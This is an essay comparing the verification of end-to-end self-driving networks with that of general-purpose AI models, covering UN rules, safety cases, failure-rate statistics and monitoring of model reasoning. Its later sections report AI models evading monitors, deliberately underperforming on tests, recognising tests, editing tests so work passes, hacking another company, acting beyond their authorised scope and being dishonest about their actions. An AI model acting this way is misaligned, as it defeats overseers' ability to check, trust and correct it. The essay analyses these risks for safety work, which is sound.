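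All three companies introduced these systems as driver assistance, so the UN rules on automated driving would not have covered them. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2 systems. The ministry planned for the standard to take effect in 2027. The draft requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. It also includes tests on tracks and public roads, and requirements for the manufacturer's safety work.

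The Chinese draft mainly tests behaviour, so a network without modules can pass. Mandatory driving tests set the same minimum for every manufacturer, which the UN's safety case does not. But manufacturers can train for a published list of manoeuvres, as they could for tests that RDW announced in advance.

### A better fit or a lower bar

Supporters of the UN approach value it for being technology-neutral. Siddartha Khastgir welcomed it for that reason in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He has an interest in the outcome because he is a research partner of Wayve and a co-author of the safety-case framework by Chen and colleagues. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, also wants technology-neutral guidance, though it raised several issues with the draft.

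A rule that required an object list would not have made cars safer, since UniAD's driving can be inconsistent with its list. Rules about outcomes also allow for designs that nobody has thought of yet. If a network's internal steps have no agreed meaning, regulators may have little besides outcomes to regulate.

The doubts are about who decides whether the safety evidence is enough. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, by contrast, federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so that anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. In 2022, France's expert told the UN working party that trust in AI depends on transparency and on being able to check that it works properly, according to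 GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A safety case meets that concern only if the authority can check the evidence behind it.

According to UN News, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Proposed guidance quoted by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison, without presuming any single approach to be better. The choice can change the result. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles if crashes not reported to the police are included, and about 2.6 if they aren't. A car with three injury crashes per million miles would therefore be safer than human drivers only if the benchmark included unreported crashes.

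The amount of evidence matters as much as the benchmark. A manufacturer might offer a million kilometres without an injury crash. By the 3/n rule, that is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.8 injury crashes per million miles, which is worse than either human figure. An authority could reject so little evidence, but the draft doesn't require it to.

Outcome-based rules fit end-to-end networks better, and they can be as strict as any fixed test if the authority sets its own thresholds and has staff who can challenge the manufacturer's statistics. Not every authority will meet those conditions, and because countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer can take its safety case to the authority it expects to ask the fewest questions.

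## Driving networks as a preview of verifying general-purpose models

Under the new UN rules, an authority will judge a car mainly by how it drives and how its maker works, since an end-to-end network leaves little else to inspect. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, face much the same problem. These models can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, and OpenAI has begun to introduce safety cases for them. Some specialists in driving safety think verifying cars shows what to expect in verifying these models.

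### Who draws the comparison

Missy Cummings, the robotics professor who suspected Waymo of switching to end-to-end learning, makes the broadest claim, that driving AI rests on "the same principles as ChatGPT" because both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input. She made it in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. The article drew on her work as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, a post she agreed to take in late 2021.

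Cummings draws five lessons. Human errors in coding replace human errors at the wheel, AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. Developers must also keep updating their models and plan for effects on the wider system, such as stopped robotaxis that block emergency vehicles. She offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" in her workshop slides, *Deploying AI*.

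Driving software resembles general-purpose models more closely now than it did in 2023. Much of it then detected objects and passed them to a planner, which is not how a chatbot produces text. Since then, Waymo's experimental EMMA has written its planned path as text, and Nvidia has built Alpamayo around a language model.

One of Cummings's examples is a March 2023 crash in which a car running the older kind of software hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's operator, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, explained that a model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the bus's true position. The crash surprised experts, which supports Cummings's point about prediction. But Cruise could still explain it afterwards, and the developer of a single end-to-end network might not be able to, which is a further loss that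 Cummings doesn't discuss.

Philip Koopman's comparison covers fewer systems. In Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he said that lessons from robotaxis apply far beyond robotaxis. He also described a book that uses robotaxis to explain the safety of embodied AI, meaning machine learning inside a physical machine. That includes humanoid robots but not chatbots or coding agents. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Koopman made that argument.

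Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford told Stanford HAI that his group searches for failures in the same way in collision-avoidance systems and language models. It often runs a huge number of simulations before finding a single failure, and it needs many failures to identify the different kinds and estimate how likely they are. Other AI models can guide the search towards likely failures. Kochenderfer thinks such testing can be only part of a safety case, because one could always run more simulations.

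OpenAI measures its efforts against aviation and nuclear power in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. Driving is the closer comparison in one respect, because carmakers already have to argue that a learned system is safe when they can't specify or read it.

### The argument and its premises

Cummings and Koopman draw lessons from driving AI of every kind. A stronger argument concerns end-to-end networks in particular, and has three premises:

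1. Learned driving systems displaced inspectable ones because they performed better.
2. Safety arguments then moved from the software's design to the car's behaviour.
3. General-purpose models begin where driving ended up, with no inspectable design.

If all three are true, developers of general-purpose models will have the same kind of trouble with verification that engineers now have with driving networks, and it will probably be worse.

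Public evidence only partly supports the claim about performance. Elluswamy didn't compare Tesla's old and new software on the same roads, and Hu and colleagues didn't test UniAD against a stack of separately built modules. Waymo and Wayve also chose learned systems partly to make maintenance and expansion easier. Waymo, which has the strongest public safety record, kept some of the older structure. Companies therefore had some choice about how much structure to give up, and developers of general-purpose models may too.

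Engineers began to verify driving systems by their behaviour rather than their design before end-to-end driving. They already had to rely on measured error rates for the neural networks used in perception. Some developers have since added safeguards around the learned driver that engineers can inspect, such as Mobileye's proven safe distances. OpenAI does something similar when it cuts a model off from the internet, because engineers can inspect a network connection without understanding the model behind it.

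General-purpose models have no modular predecessor with comparable abilities to fall back on, but many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text for signs of trouble, much as engineers used to check a car's object list. Tesla's network no longer relies on a readable intermediate step of this kind, and OpenAI's latest results suggest that the chain of thought is becoming less informative.

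### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose a coding agent can't make a program pass its tests, so it edits the tests. A monitor can easily catch this if the agent first writes that it plans to cheat. If the agent writes only that it is "updating the test files", the monitor has to judge from the edits whether they were legitimate.

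OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. They found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

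Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Before Astra, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought and had counted this as support for monitoring as a safeguard, but that support is now weaker. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

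OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This drop is encouraging if the flags are equally sensitive for both models. If they depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, part of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less.

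Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts feared that the technique would become normal among other developers and lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI's overview gives no cause for Astra's decline, so the architecture may not be responsible. But if developers adopt less readable designs for efficiency, they will be making the same kind of trade as Tesla, which gave up software that was easier to debug.

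Nvidia and OpenAI also differ on whether to train the reasoning text. Nvidia rewarded Alpamayo for stating good reasons and for acting on them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that the automated graders used in training not see a model's reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing "I'll cheat" may learn to leave the sentence out and cheat anyway. OpenAI gives up the chance to correct bad reasoning directly so that the text stays useful as evidence.

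OpenAI monitors its model's internal activity as well as its text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect this activity each time the model produces a token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. Like the auxiliary outputs of Tesla's driving network, these classifiers don't by themselves show what caused an action.

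In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability that developers could raise as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, then

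perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Outsiders can check perplexity, like a car's speed, without understanding the network, provided they all use the same text and allow for differences in how models divide it into tokens. But perplexity measures capability, not monitorability, and training with rewards can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, so other evaluations would have to catch it.

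### Safety cases before training

A carmaker seeking type approval makes its safety argument before the car goes on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation earlier, during training. Developers would have to produce it before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, the industry's term for its most capable models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

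The earlier deadline makes sense because a general-purpose model with software tools can do harm before its release, while a driving network that learns from recordings can't hit anyone until an engineer installs it in a car. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain the agents. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment.

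According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn rewards. It also asks them to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alert. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

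Much of this concerns how the developer works. A developer could complete such a list without knowing how often its model misbehaves, as with the 150 arguments in the Warwick framework for driving. These precautions can't establish that a model is safe, but they are necessary because altered records and leaky sandboxes would make any other evidence hard to trust.

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try. The first argument is the simplest, but carmakers have never been able to use it because any car at normal speed can kill a pedestrian. OpenAI can no longer use the first argument for cyberattacks, because it rates Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Like carmakers, OpenAI therefore has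 to base its argument on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. As with two channels in a car, this helps far less if the layers fail together. Joint failures in a car happen by accident, but a capable agent could search for one, for instance by trying routes out of the sandbox until it finds one that the monitor doesn't detect. OpenAI tests for this by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A defender trained in much the same way as the attacker may share its blind spots.

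In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the safety-assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They work at the University of York, which also produced the AMLAS method used for SMIRK, and they expect a safety case to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". OpenAI's definition, an evidence-based argument "about risk", leaves out the context and the requirement that the risk be acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and attributes this to the new complexity that appears at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

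### Specification, domain and human baseline

Correct behavior is easier to specify for driving than for general-purpose models. Traffic law states much of what a car must do, and Mobileye reduced safe following to a formula, although nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like. No comparable set of rules exists for "help the user with this project". OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. What an instruction permits depends on what the user meant, which is as hard to write down as Tesla's decision about the puddle. General-purpose models are easier to verify in a few tasks, such as formal mathematics, where a program can check the whole answer.

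Driving systems also have a clearer operating boundary than general-purpose models. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who handles a departure from the operating environment that a safety case covers. He finds the usual definition of a safety case strained even for cars, and in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* Koopman (2025) asks whether it is "broken", given that streets change and cars meet vehicles their designers didn't expect. But Waymo could stop using freeways when its cars had trouble with construction zones there. A developer couldn't restrict the subjects a general-purpose model handles in the same way without making it much less useful.

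The developer can instead restrict what the model can access. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, then lets employees use them before releasing them. This is a kind of operational design domain, based on what the model can access rather than what people ask it to do. Cummings advises regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly, which is easier to do for access than for subject matter. The boundary becomes less useful as customers connect the model to their own files, accounts and tools.

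Driving is also easier to assess because human drivers give carmakers a baseline, though people dispute how to use it. Cummings objects to the often-repeated statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes, because NHTSA's own report described the driver's error as the last event in a chain, not the cause. Analysts can still compare injuries per mile for human drivers and automated cars. OpenAI could likewise compare how often Astra and human programmers delete the wrong file. It would struggle to find a baseline for the Hugging Face attack, because nobody records how often employees given a difficult task respond by hacking another company.

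### Counting harm and retraining

Car crashes are separate events, and insurers, police and regulators record many of them. Harm from a general-purpose model can be harder to count, such as a subtle software flaw that nobody notices for a year or bad advice that a user never traces to the model. Some failures can be counted, but heavy use makes the results less reassuring. Suppose a developer runs 54,000 test tasks and sees no case of a certain serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be one in 18,000. At that rate, if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail this way about 56 times a day.

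Testing itself is easier for general-purpose models. A developer can run a coding agent on a copy of a real project, which is much closer to the original than a generated street is to a real one. The developer can also run thousands of copies at once, while Waymo needed years to build up its mileage. This helps with common failures, but not with harms so severe that even one case in the record would be unacceptable. For those risks, driving systems remain easier to verify.

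Retraining weakens old evidence in both fields. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in alignment tests and in staying within its authorised scope. It was more often dishonest about what it had done. The good results for Astra, released less than a month earlier, did not carry over to the new model. Repeating the stored tests revealed the problem before release.

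New abilities make old tests less useful, especially for general-purpose models. A better driving network still faces much the same roads as the one it replaces, apart from changes such as new kinds of bus and scooter, so the old scenarios remain relevant. A better general-purpose model is given new kinds of work, which the old tests may not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use. Developers of driving networks therefore have an easier time verifying a retrained model, though no one in either field can say how much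 of the old evidence still applies.

### Models that recognise tests

The two fields differ most in how much secrecy protects a test. An authority can keep its driving tests secret so that a carmaker can't train for them. Secrecy gives less protection against a model that can infer from an unusual request or an artificial set of files that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before.

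The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of the n tests in which it shows no failure. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate becomes

F = 3/(n · (1 − r))

If the model recognises none of 3,000 clean tests as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.1%. The bound rises to 1% if it recognises 90% of them, and to about 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, clean results place no bound on that rate, however many there are.

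OpenAI recommends that developers track test recognition and set a level at which it blocks further progress. Developers can estimate r by looking for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning. A model that controls its reasoning better can leave those remarks out, so lower monitorability also makes test results harder to interpret. Astra's undetected underperformance shows that a model can behave differently in a test without the monitors noticing, although researchers had pushed Astra to do so. No comparable behaviour has been found in the driving networks of Tesla, Wayve or Waymo, which makes them much easier to verify.

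### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object to treating cars as a preview of other AI systems. In *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, Angwin (2023) complained that distant disaster scenarios were distracting regulators while self-driving cars were already causing harm. She quoted Heidy Khlaaf, a software safety engineer, who called theories of AI-caused extinction "a distraction tactic". This was a fair argument about priorities in a year when Cummings linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, but it doesn't show that cars and general-purpose models pose different technical problems. The Hugging Face attack has also made it harder to treat harm from general-purpose models as distant.

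A technical objection is that driving doesn't involve the hardest part of the problem, which is verifying a model that might evade its monitors. The 3/n rule, secret tests and independent channels all assume that failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching. That assumption is reasonable for a driving network, which outputs little more than steering and acceleration and has no evident way to look for gaps in its supervision. Experience with cars is therefore little help in verifying a model that might do so. It is still a useful guide to problems that arise without evasion, such as shared blind spots and evidence that stops being valid with each new version.

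General-purpose models are easier to verify than driving networks in some ways, so verifying them isn't necessarily harder overall. A runtime checker in a car has a fraction of a second to act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That leaves time for a person to investigate if the task is slow, but a fast agent could do a great deal of damage in an hour.

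Driving can also be an encouraging example. Waymo expanded gradually, kept separate checks on its learned driver, and now has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, all without a complete specification or a proof that its network is safe. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its long-running model, whose limited use revealed failures that testing had missed. On this view, developers of general-purpose models don't need to solve verification before deployment if they deploy slowly and correct what goes wrong.

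Learning from failures works when the early ones are small and visible. A robotaxi crash usually harms a few people at most, and leaves a damaged car and a log. Even then, the remaining problems can be hard to fix. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that the safety of autonomous vehicles depends on rare situations, and that recent recalls have made it feel "like we might be losing". He expects remote human assistance to matter more than people think. If a general-purpose model made a serious mistake across thousands of customers' systems at once, or concealed one, its developer would have much less opportunity to learn from small failures.

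Gradual deployment also slows a company down while its competitors advance. Cummings wrote in 2023 that calling for even a pause on AI was irresponsible, and preferred government limits. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. A carmaker in Europe knows that its rivals need type approval too. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, but its members would be the companies whose models it is meant to constrain.
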